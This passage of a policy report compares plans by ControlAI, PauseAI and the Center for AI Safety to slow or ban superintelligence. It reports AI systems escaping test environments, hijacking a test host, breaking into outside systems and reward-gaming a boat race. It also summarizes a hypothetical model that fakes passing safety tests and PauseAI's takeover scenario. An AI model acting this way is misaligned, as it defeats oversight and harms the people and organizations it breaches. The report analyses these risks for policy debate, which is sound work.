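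The plan leaves human researchers free to improve AI, whereas MIRI's draft would restrict their work too. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* called this kind of progress the plan's primary weakness, because governments cannot easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. If compute needs fell threefold a year for only the first ten of the plan's twenty years, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start would take less than 2 × 10^19 by the end, or about half a day on a single H100. Limits on hardware would then offer little protection, and the plan would depend on regulators' ability to recognize dangerous systems directly.

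### Licences and limits on data centres

Developers of the most capable systems would need a licence. National regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Under the plan, these regulators would be independent enough from politics to use such powers. That would be difficult in China, where regulators answer to the ruling party and local officials have reasons to protect successful companies, so international inspectors would have to provide much of the scrutiny.

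ControlAI would cap the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Miotti compares this to limits on nuclear material, which let inspectors calculate how long a country would need to build a bomb after breaking an agreement. As an illustration, a data centre performing 10^18 useful operations per second would take about three years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which should give inspectors time to notice. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same site could produce an equally capable model in about six weeks, so the cap would have to fall as well.

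A developer might try to avoid the cap by spreading one training run across a hundred sites. Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that governments could monitor and punish it. His answer depends partly on current training methods. To catch improvements that the hardware rules miss, he proposes comparing AI systems with remote workers. An AI that outperformed them would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation its training had used.

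This test is hard to reconcile with another of his predictions. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that, at current rates, a society without superintelligence would still automate the vast majority of labour during the twenty years. An AI that can replace most office workers would presumably outperform remote workers and so face the tightest rules. Many specialized systems might do the work instead, or governments might license more general ones, but either would limit the automation he describes.

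### Why twenty years

Miotti calls the twenty-year figure a "forcing function" because it makes policymakers ask whether a set of measures would prevent superintelligence for that long, not just help a little. He chose twenty years because governments take a long time to build institutions and large projects usually overrun. He said some people found the period too long, while those who knew how slowly institutions develop tended to think it might be too short.

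These arguments explain why a short prohibition would be inadequate, but they don't show that twenty years would be enough. ControlAI doesn't derive the figure from an estimate of how long scientists will need to learn to control advanced AI. The podcast's host suggested that the prohibition should last as long as the problem remains unsolved, with twenty years as a number for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed. Still, ControlAI's plan to build the necessary science in about two decades implies more optimism about alignment than MIRI's warning that the work could take generations.

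*A Narrow Path* estimates that superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years of the paper's publication in 2024, or between 2027 and 2039. Miotti said this range combines estimates from people in the field. The early end roughly follows a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The late end allows for the possibility that making models larger stops working well and progress depends on better algorithms. A twenty-year prohibition that began in 2024 would therefore delay superintelligence by five to seventeen years.

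ControlAI relies on other people's forecasts in its public campaign too. Its page *What is AI Extinction Risk?* warns that many experts think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and quotes three people in support. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton says AI may overtake people in only a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest. An earlier version of the page, *Extinction from AI*, uses the same three quotations.

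All three expect rapid progress, but their predictions are not representative of the field. As noted earlier, the median machine learning researcher expected superintelligence in a couple of decades. Some of the plan's references are also weak. One reader who checked the introduction to *A Narrow Path* judged that about half of its factual claims had adequate support, which he thought was normal for advocacy. Another objected to its claim that companies treat superintelligence as a question of when, not if, because the cited sources use phrases such as "could arrive".

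Miotti's main answer is that the exact date matters little, because governments move slowly and would be in serious trouble whether they had three years or fifteen. This is a good reason to start work early, but a weaker one for imposing the full prohibition immediately, since a government that expected fifteen years could first set up regulators and develop tests, then tighten the rules as AI improved.

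### The difficulty of writing the prohibitions into law

Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were using their own models to speed up their engineers' work. The practice has since spread, so a ban that might once have kept companies from relying on AI for research would now require them to change how they work.

*A Narrow Path* would forbid AI from playing a "major role" in improving other AI. AI could still legally correct typing errors in code or write trivial functions, but programmers often let an AI write the first version of a function and then edit it. Hundreds of small contributions could greatly speed up a project even if none seemed major. A commenter on the plan argued that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter.

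ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", its term for AI that developers produce through mathematical optimization instead of writing the code by hand, so ordinary software would be exempt. The commenter pointed out that this definition still seems to include ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI system. The definition makes it fairly clear which systems the rule covers, but not how much help from those systems the rule allows.

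Miotti accepts that the boundary is unclear. He told the podcast that laws always have difficult cases and that courts could settle them. This is reasonable for most laws, but it fits poorly with a plan to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a court might take years to decide whether a project was illegal. He also said that the rule would not stop Nvidia from using AI to design chips, although better chips would speed up AI development.

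Escape is also difficult to define. Miotti's example was a security test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a broken challenge. The model gained control of the system hosting the test and started a new copy of the challenge that it could solve. It crossed one barrier but did not leave the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out.

More serious cases followed. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had compromised three organizations during tests. It attributed the models' internet access to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, not to a deliberate escape. These incidents support ControlAI's concern but also show why the ability to escape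 is hard to define. It depends partly on how well people have built and configured the model's environment, so a regulator would need a standard test environment before it could call any model incapable of escape.

The rule on predictable limits may have the widest effects. A developer would have to show in advance that a system lacks dangerous abilities, for example by proving that its training data included no chemistry. This is manageable for AlphaFold, which works only on proteins. But Miotti says developers of general models may still be discovering new abilities a year after testing. He believes researchers could learn to set reliable limits on these models, but says nobody has done so yet. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they might have to ban many of today's chatbots, even though ControlAI says it opposes only superintelligence.

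*Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), written for a short policy research event, examined the plan's policies one by one and reached a similar conclusion. It found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, and too few incentives for countries to join.

### From a plan to a bill

ControlAI has since turned its plan into a campaign for legislation. ControlAI argues that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because whoever builds it first would hand power to the AI. Like MIRI's objection to a national project, this argument depends on alignment remaining unsolved.

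In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons, drafted by ControlAI, that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Sobel called it the first bill in any G7 parliament aimed at banning superintelligence. The day before he introduced it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a small audience in Westminster, including some MPs, that there was a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

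The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This avoids the need to measure intelligence, but the definition might also fit a specialized hacking program that could disable police communications but isn't smarter than people in general. A court could also struggle to decide whether an untested system had the power to defeat the authorities.

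The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on its rules for "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence, which the government could monitor and restrict. These powers might let ministers limit AI that improves AI, as *A Narrow Path* proposes, and act before anyone built a system that met the main definition. Ministers would also have to settle many of the same questions about where to set the limits.

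More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They make up about 5% of the two houses. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the date of the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, but describes further progress as unlikely. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

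Other British proposals would apply later, after a company has built a dangerous system. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a power to halt a runaway AI before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected this too. Like MIRI's off switch, the power would help only if warning signs came in time.

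ControlAI also advised on an American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British and American efforts to growing fears that powerful AI could escape human control. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI research until new safety rules were in place. This goes further than ControlAI's plan, which promises to leave most development alone. The Republican majority in Congress is unlikely to support a bill that conflicts with the White House's AI policy.

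Both bills would require their governments to seek a global treaty. Miotti says that only international agreements, not national laws, can stop another country from building superintelligence. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so a British ban would bind few of them. Its main value to ControlAI would therefore be as a precedent that helps persuade larger countries to negotiate.

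## PauseAI's demand for a global pause

PauseAI also wants a treaty, but it seeks one mainly through public pressure, with protests, local groups and letters to politicians. Its demand also covers systems far less capable than superintelligence. In October 2024, PauseAI asked governments to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, unless developers could guarantee that the new systems were safe.

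### The treaty

PauseAI proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would approve training runs and decide which finished models companies may release. Developers would need its approval for models above a fairly low size. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Training a model that crossed any of the three limits described earlier (10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or abilities beyond GPT-4's) would be illegal without a guarantee of safety. Independent testers would also check each model for dangerous capabilities before release, so a company might lawfully train a model but not be allowed to release it.

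Nobody can currently give such a guarantee, so the strict rule would work as a ban. Solving alignment would not be enough to end the ban, because PauseAI also wants advanced AI under democratic control and considers superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment soon could still support a long pause. In September 2025, PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short.

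### Limits that companies have already passed

In February 2025, PauseAI replaced its comparison to GPT-4 with a test score. The strict rule would now cover any model expected to score above 86%, roughly GPT-4's score, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The limits on parameters and computing power stayed the same. A score gives inspectors something definite to check, but it is a poor measure of danger because a developer could train a harmless model to do well on the exam or a dangerous one to do badly.

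Companies passed GPT-4's level long ago, so these limits are now below the strongest existing models. Because the strict rule covers training, companies could keep their stronger models, subject to the checks on deployment, while a newcomer could not lawfully train a weaker one to compete. Raising the limits to the level of today's best models would remove this disparity, but it would also allow many more companies to build systems close to the most dangerous ones.

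The 2025 version also calls for a new way of making treaties, because the AI summits had produced nothing binding and ordinary negotiations take years. PauseAI wants a fast process that includes the United States and China and that no single country can veto. The last two aims conflict, because a treaty without the United States would not bind most of the leading companies, so the United States could block an effective pause by staying out. MIRI accepts this problem, and its draft gives both countries a formal veto.

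By April 2026, PauseAI had named its proposed agency the AI Safety Agency and added a veto for countries. A large enough coalition could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even after the agency found it safe, including over objections to the system's instructions or values. This would give countries without AI companies some bargaining power over who benefits. Ending the pause would also depend on agreement about what the AI should do, which could take longer than the technical work.

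### Other ways to slow AI down

PauseAI would ban training AI on copyrighted material and hold developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. It argues that the copyright ban would slow both progress toward superintelligence and the growth of inequality. The effect on progress may be modest. PauseAI's own *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, an article from early 2024, notes that companies have begun to train models on AI-generated text and other data. Large developers could also buy licences. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful with today's models, but courts could not award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

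For the longer term, PauseAI suggests the limits on new algorithms and better hardware described earlier. In 2024, it said governments could enforce the publication limits as they enforce bans on illegal pornography. The 2026 version instead cites biosecurity, where some limits on dangerous research already exist. This comparison is closer, but a publication ban would do little about methods that companies develop and use in secret. The hardware limits could cover chip design, chipmaking machines, and quantum computing, so they would affect many fields outside AI.

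### A small chance of very early arrival

MIRI argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whenever it comes. PauseAI argues for acting now because the date is uncertain, and its 2024 article urges action on "the small chance that we could be months away".

This argument depends on the chance that superintelligence arrives very soon, not on the median forecast. Suppose someone expects superintelligence around 2045 but sees a 3% chance of it within the next twelve months. If they also think an unprepared world would have a 50% chance of catastrophe, their estimates imply a 1.5% risk of catastrophe within a year. Someone whose median is 2030 might give the next twelve months a somewhat higher chance, but both have reason to worry. PauseAI can therefore appeal to people who reject the short timelines common inside AI companies.

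The same reasoning would support a pause every year, no matter how many years passed without superintelligence. A pause would also do harm every year, including by delaying medicines and other benefits, so the size of the small chance matters. PauseAI's evidence for that chance is uneven. The article cites Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024. That year passed without AGI, the more likely outcome under his estimate. The article also cites Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann's estimate of a 30% chance that the model Claude 3 could copy itself without human help after extra training and clever prompting. That estimate is harder to check because it concerns what the model could do under the right conditions.

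PauseAI said that weak AGI had already arrived. It relied on a question from the forecasting site Metaculus that sets four tests, including a school exam and an old video game. By PauseAI's own count, GPT-4 had clearly passed two of them. A model that passed all four might still be unable to do original research.

In the article, PauseAI's preferred measure is the "Ilya threshold", the point at which AI does AI research better than someone like Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. PauseAI thinks AI could then improve itself in rounds lasting weeks, or minutes if changing the software that runs a model were enough. It sees another danger point when AI can hack better than the best human hackers, and said in 2024 that AI had reached neither point. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that AI has moved closer to the second, but doesn't show that AI has surpassed the best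 hackers.

Supporters make the same kind of argument. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher in November 2026 who said experts were warning that superintelligence could "potentially" come in one or two years. He wanted an immediate moratorium because of that possibility and did not claim it was certain.

### The case that AI would take over

PauseAI's case for a pause depends on superintelligence being dangerous, which *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* tries to show in four steps. The steps are that someone builds a superintelligence that pursues goals in the real world, some copy of it tries to take over, the attempt succeeds, and the result is bad for most people. PauseAI also lists as a premise that the takeover would be permanent, but supports this only with the remark that a ruling AI could stop its rivals.

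The first step is sound except for its timing. A language model only responds to text, but simple software can feed its output back to it and set it to work on a goal, as the program AutoGPT did with GPT-4. If superintelligence comes, agents built on it will probably follow quickly. PauseAI concedes that superintelligence might arrive next month or take decades.

The second step in PauseAI's argument is that control over the world helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI told to calculate pi could use every computer on Earth. Not every AI has to think this way, because a single takeover attempt may be enough. If 500 copies each had an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be over 99%. But copies of one model share their training, so they would tend to behave alike. A model with safe goals would not become dangerous just because a company ran more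 copies. PauseAI also expects the first AI capable of a takeover to attempt one immediately, although an AI that was unsure of winning might wait. Its other route to a takeover, in which a person orders an AI to seize power, is more robust. An AI that reliably followed instructions would make this easier.

PauseAI bases its case for an AI's success on seven advantages of software over people, including speed, memory, perfect cooperation between copies and the ability to improve itself. Some of the comparisons are misleading. Like MIRI, PauseAI points out that chips run far faster than the brain, but a large model needs a vast number of chip operations to produce a single word. An AI would also depend at first on people to supply its electricity and repair its data centres. PauseAI replies that the AI could earn money, hire workers, blackmail people and take control of robots.

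The main gap in this step is that it doesn't rule out people having AI on their side. PauseAI mentions the possibility of an aligned superintelligence that stops the others, but doesn't explain why this would fail. Whether such a defense would work depends partly on takeoff speed. If one system pulls far ahead of the rest within weeks, defenders may have nothing comparable. If progress is gradual, an ambitious system would face many others of similar strength, and a takeover lasting months, which PauseAI considers possible, would leave time to respond.

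Like MIRI, PauseAI assumes in the last step that most goals an AI might have would leave no place for people. The objection to MIRI's evolution analogy applies here too, because developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than drawing them at random. PauseAI adds that even an AI under human control could end democracy if its owner used it to manipulate people. This danger remains even if alignment is easy.

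PauseAI concludes that if its premises are true, the likelihood of takeover "approaches certainty" as AI surpasses human abilities. But the premises are only likely. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given the previous ones, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. PauseAI asks the world to act on small chances, so 41% is more than enough for its case. The claim of near-certainty is easy for critics to attack and doesn't make the case for a pause much stronger.

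### One demand and five conditions

PauseAI's leaders see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would support a better means if one appeared. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the organization's chief executive, explain the strategy in a mid-2026 statement, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They argue that a movement needs one clear demand because people cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies.

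They think the missing ingredient is political reward. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. A politician in her position can accept every argument and still lose by acting on it. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause and divide the work among different groups:

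| Condition | Who works on it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate that rewards leaders for signing | PauseAI |
| Agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is the responsible choice | Mostly experts and policy groups |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive | PauseAI |
| A technical and legal framework ready for use | Mostly experts and policy groups |
| The ability to turn a sudden event into political action | PauseAI |

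The division follows the activist Bill Moyer, who argued that movements need people in four roles. In PauseAI's version, ordinary citizens and experts spread concern, reformers such as MIRI and ControlAI brief politicians and draft policies, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda. PauseAI takes the fourth role, the "change agent", which organizes concerned citizens into a group politicians can see and count.

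A recent case suggests that governments can act without such a group. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. A commenter on the statement pointed out that no visible public campaign had asked for this. Fournes answered that one official had done it overnight and the next could undo it just as quickly. His answer is convincing for a pause that must last years, but the case still shows that a few officials can move faster than a mass movement in an emergency.

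The institute's article also argues that a pause would fail because nobody can verify how capable the most advanced AI is. This is a bigger problem for PauseAI's test-score limit than for its limit on computing power, because inspectors can track chips and data centres without measuring a model's abilities.

PauseAI is also weakest in the countries that matter most to its third condition. It has no organized presence in China or elsewhere in Asia, and it leaves the United States to a separate organization. Da Rui and Fournes hope that pressure in many countries will make a treaty easier for China and the United States to accept, and they plan to build chapters in Asia. One commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted having no evidence for the figure.

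The strategy will also probably be too slow if superintelligence arrives early. PauseAI says superintelligence could be months away, but its leaders expect to need two or three years to build a large enough movement, and a treaty would come after that. PauseAI responds that a shocking event could bring in huge numbers of people at once, provided organizers are ready for them. It also urges immediate national pauses, but its *mitigating pause failures* concedes that these might not cover the time before a treaty.

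### Protests and allies

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. PauseAI (2026) reports that more than 300 marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, and calls the march the largest protest so far specifically about AI. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle.

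PauseAI's UK chapter organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms of existing AI, so the turnout doesn't measure support for PauseAI alone. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a meeting afterwards. An attendee disputed this in the comments, saying that each table had only listed its concerns and that the organizers had agreed on the demand before the march. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. A broad membership helps PauseAI grow, but it could also make the group focus less on its main demand.

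Pull the Plug uses direct action. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes members unfurling a banner and shouting at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. PauseAI uses peaceful protests to show how many people support it, and its leaders refuse to ally with groups they expect to foster violence. When three men went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, PauseAI said it was not responsible for the strikes but praised the men's willingness to do something uncomfortable.

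PauseAI US is a separate charity with its own leadership, and it had three employees in mid-2026. One employee said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. Its leader, Holly Elmore, tells people who work at AI companies that their work is morally wrong. Several commenters on the 2026 statement objected to her personal attacks on others in AI safety, while others defended her. One critic argued that the shared name ties the two organizations' reputations together, whatever their legal status.

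Other groups in the United States now call for a stop too. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October 2026 as part of a nationwide action. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but not PauseAI or PauseAI US. Such coalitions could supply some of the American pressure that PauseAI's plan lacks, though their members may want a freeze for quite different reasons.

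### Money and the October deadline

By mid-2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 since its founding in 2023. Da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October 2026. PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to keep its central team running, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand much faster. Fournes said he was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

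Interest rose sharply as the deadline approached. Formosa Deportiva reported in early October that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week when a departing Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone. By then PauseAI had groups in 17 countries, and Fournes was still in charge. On 21 November, its UK chapter led hundreds of people to Downing Street, according to *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026). The movement was still active after its deadline, but volunteers can organize a march without the paid central team, so the protest is weak evidence that the team found lasting funds.

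## The Center for AI Safety's four sources of risk and its policy platform

The Center for AI Safety has no single demand comparable to PauseAI's call for a pause. Its proposals range from subsidies for American chip factories to preparations for sabotaging a rival country's AI projects. This range reflects the Center's view that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways and that no one measure would prevent them all.

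Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, cofounded the Center in San Francisco in 2022. It became widely known in 2023 for the Statement on AI Risk, which called in one sentence for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* (Scharfenberg, 2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the people Hendrycks persuaded to sign. Rivals could agree on the statement because it names no policy. A signer could support a ban on superintelligence, more money for safety research, or faster development so that a careful company builds it first.

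### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a much fuller account. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, racing, organizational accidents and rogue AI, which roughly match the four routes to harm described earlier.

One person may be enough to cause a catastrophe through malicious use. If thousands of people can use a model that helps design pathogens, everyone's safety depends on the most hostile or reckless of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people already had the skill, training and equipment to create new pathogens. The price of made-to-order DNA was halving about every 15 months, which would make it 256 times cheaper in ten years. They expect AI assistants to give many more people the necessary skill and argue that the danger grows in proportion. This is true only if the newcomers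 are as likely to attack as the experts and if a lack of knowledge is what stops them, but a group with good instructions might still fail at the laboratory work.

The paper illustrates each danger with a story. In the malicious use story, a biotechnology company shares a model for designing medicines with approved researchers, and within weeks someone leaks it online. An extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus uses the model to design one with a long incubation period. The virus infects millions of people before anyone detects it.

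To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues would let people use dangerous capabilities only through a cloud service that checks their identity. Developers would have to show that a model posed minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing it for anyone to download, and would be legally liable for harm they could have prevented. But they also warn that a government frightened of terrorism might go too far, keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands and using it to watch everyone else. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but a regime run largely by AI might never give its opponents that opportunity.

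Competition can lead people to take risks that none of them wants. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, perhaps extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If giving AI more control would prevent defeat whenever it didn't cause extinction, the leaders would refuse only if they considered extinction at least about ten times as bad as losing (0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9). Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may not think extinction is that much worse. Their opponents can reason the same way, so both sides take the risk.

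In the paper's story about an arms race, each military gives AI the power to retaliate because human officers would respond too slowly. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back. The other side's system retaliates, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began. A milder version happened in financial markets during the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, although prices soon recovered.

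Companies face a slower version of the same pressure. Firms that replace staff with AI outcompete firms that don't, and the AI systems that spread most widely are the useful, appealing ones that people hesitate to switch off. People could end up dependent on systems they no longer understand, even if no AI seizes power. The remedies are safety rules that bind every competitor, human control over nuclear launches, and international agreements with strong verification. Hendrycks and colleagues added that governments might eventually need to control general-purpose AI directly, perhaps through a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They considered a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover.

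Accidents can happen without hostile users or fierce competitors. The paper's examples include the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, both in 1986. AI companies have made smaller mistakes. OpenAI researchers training a model to write uplifting text once accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit writing.

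In the story for this source, a company's chief risk officer warns in a boardroom meeting that the next model could help criminals hack critical systems. The other executives reply that their competitors do even less about safety, and the officer reluctantly approves the plan. After a second dispute, the officer resigns, bound by an agreement not to criticize the company. Terrorists later use a new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

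Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to present positive evidence of safety before they begin training, rather than only report that they found no problem. They also recommend outside testers who try to make the model misbehave, gradual releases, an audit team that reports to the board, and security strong enough to resist foreign governments. At least 30% of a company's research scientists would work on safety. The paper sets a strict standard for safety work. Research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too, so a project reduces overall risk only if it improves safety relative to capability.

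A rogue AI, in the paper's terms, is a system that pursues goals against human interests. It might exploit a badly chosen measure of success, as an OpenAI system did in a boat-racing game. The system earned points for hitting targets, so it kept circling three of them instead of finishing the race. An AI's goals might also drift as it learns. Or it might seek power, for the reasons MIRI and PauseAI give, and hide this during testing. In the paper's last story, a company trains a model until it passes every safety test, but the model has only learned how to pass. It behaves helpfully until society depends on it too heavily to switch it off, and then pursues its own ends.

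The remedies here include basic research on how to detect deception and understand a model's internal workings. Companies would not give AI open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, or use it where shutting it down would be very disruptive. The boldest proposal is an international off switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world, whereas MIRI's off switch would mainly stop the development of new AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are less certain than MIRI or PauseAI. They call their premises about power-seeking AI plausible and their discussion of drifting goals speculative.

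### How the sources make one another worse

The four sources are harder to separate in practice than in the taxonomy. NASA had little need to beat the Soviet Union by 1986, but its managers still felt pressure to launch on schedule. The boardroom story could illustrate any of the first three sources, since the executives excuse weak safeguards by pointing to their competitors, and the final harm comes from terrorists.

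Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such chains. A company in a race might save money on security, which makes it easier for someone to steal a model and use it in an attack. Or a hurried company with a poor safety culture might mistake improvements in capability for improvements in safety. Its models would then advance faster, leaving less time to learn how to control them. An arms race would make any loss of control deadlier, because the AI would already have weapons.

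The paper recommends several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. Racing can make this protection much less effective. Suppose a company has three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous failures, independently of one another. Together they miss one in a thousand. If competition weakens every layer until each misses 30%, together they miss 27 in a thousand, or 27 times as many. In reality the layers would probably not fail independently, because the same rushed managers run all of them.

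A mixed platform makes sense when there are several sources of risk and it isn't clear which danger will come first. PauseAI's pause would delay rogue AI, but terrorists could still misuse existing models. Identity checks would hinder terrorists but wouldn't stop a company from losing control of its own system. Public control might end a race between companies while concentrating power in a government.

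A long list also lets politicians choose the items that are politically easiest for them. MIRI and PauseAI avoid this by making one central demand, but they are less likely to succeed early as a result.

### The Action Fund's priorities

The Center's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, says its purpose is to maintain US leadership in AI and protect the country against AI-related security threats. According to the Fund's *Action Fund Team*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. The priorities below come from the Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, and this report matches them to the four sources of risk.

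| Priority | Main asks | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|
| US chip manufacturing | Federal investment, immigration reform for skilled workers, faster permits | Racing, but only by strengthening one competitor |
| Compute security | Better-enforced export controls, a registry of advanced chips, chips that stop working in unauthorized countries | Malicious use and racing |
| Protection against malicious use | Safeguards on AI, protection for whistleblowers, "know-your-customer" reporting by AI providers | Malicious use and, to a small extent, accidents |
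| International cooperation | US leadership of a network of AI safety institutes, joint chip controls, technical standards | Racing and, indirectly, accidents and rogue AI |

The Action Fund supports chip manufacturing in America because the American AI industry depends on Taiwan. It argues that if China invaded Taiwan, China could keep expanding its own AI industry while the United States fell far behind. Factories in America would make such a crisis less damaging. They wouldn't slow the race, and by the reasoning of the 2023 paper they might speed it up, since each side's gains give the other a reason to hurry. The Action Fund has also joined a coalition that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition*.

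Compute security is the most direct remedy on the list. The CAIS Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would help officials find smuggled AI chips by requiring chips to verify their location. *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024, and stresses that location verification can work without "kill switches". Yet the Action Fund's own priorities, which predate the endorsement, call for chips that become unusable in the wrong country, which is a kind of kill switch.

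The platform gives rogue AI the least attention. None of its proposals would let an official stop a training run or require a developer to show that its model is controllable, and it omits both the international off switch and the demand for evidence of safety before training. It addresses organizational accidents only slightly better, because its whistleblower protections cover reports of security threats but it doesn't require audits or a risk officer.

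The most likely reason is political. Export controls restrict China and smugglers, and factory subsidies give American companies money, but rules against rogue AI would restrict American companies first. Hendrycks has seen such restrictions fail. He helped write California's SB 1047, which the Action Fund co-sponsored, and he blamed its veto on opposition from Silicon Valley, according to Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025).

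Hendrycks also works on company practice as an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, for $1 a year, and the data company Scale AI, for $12. He told an audience in October 2025 that xAI had added checks and delays to its update process after its chatbot, Grok, made antisemitic remarks. The 2023 paper recommends this kind of change, but a company that adopts it voluntarily can also drop it. The token pay removes one conflict of interest, though an adviser who needs the company's cooperation may still hesitate to criticize it.

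The political limits remained after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects bipartisan majorities for stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling. A broader AI law would probably face a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, supporters would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin also sees less certain signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. If he is right, Congress may be ready to do more about rogue AI than the Action Fund requests in its list.

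The list may be out of date, since it still refers to the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

### Deterrence by sabotage

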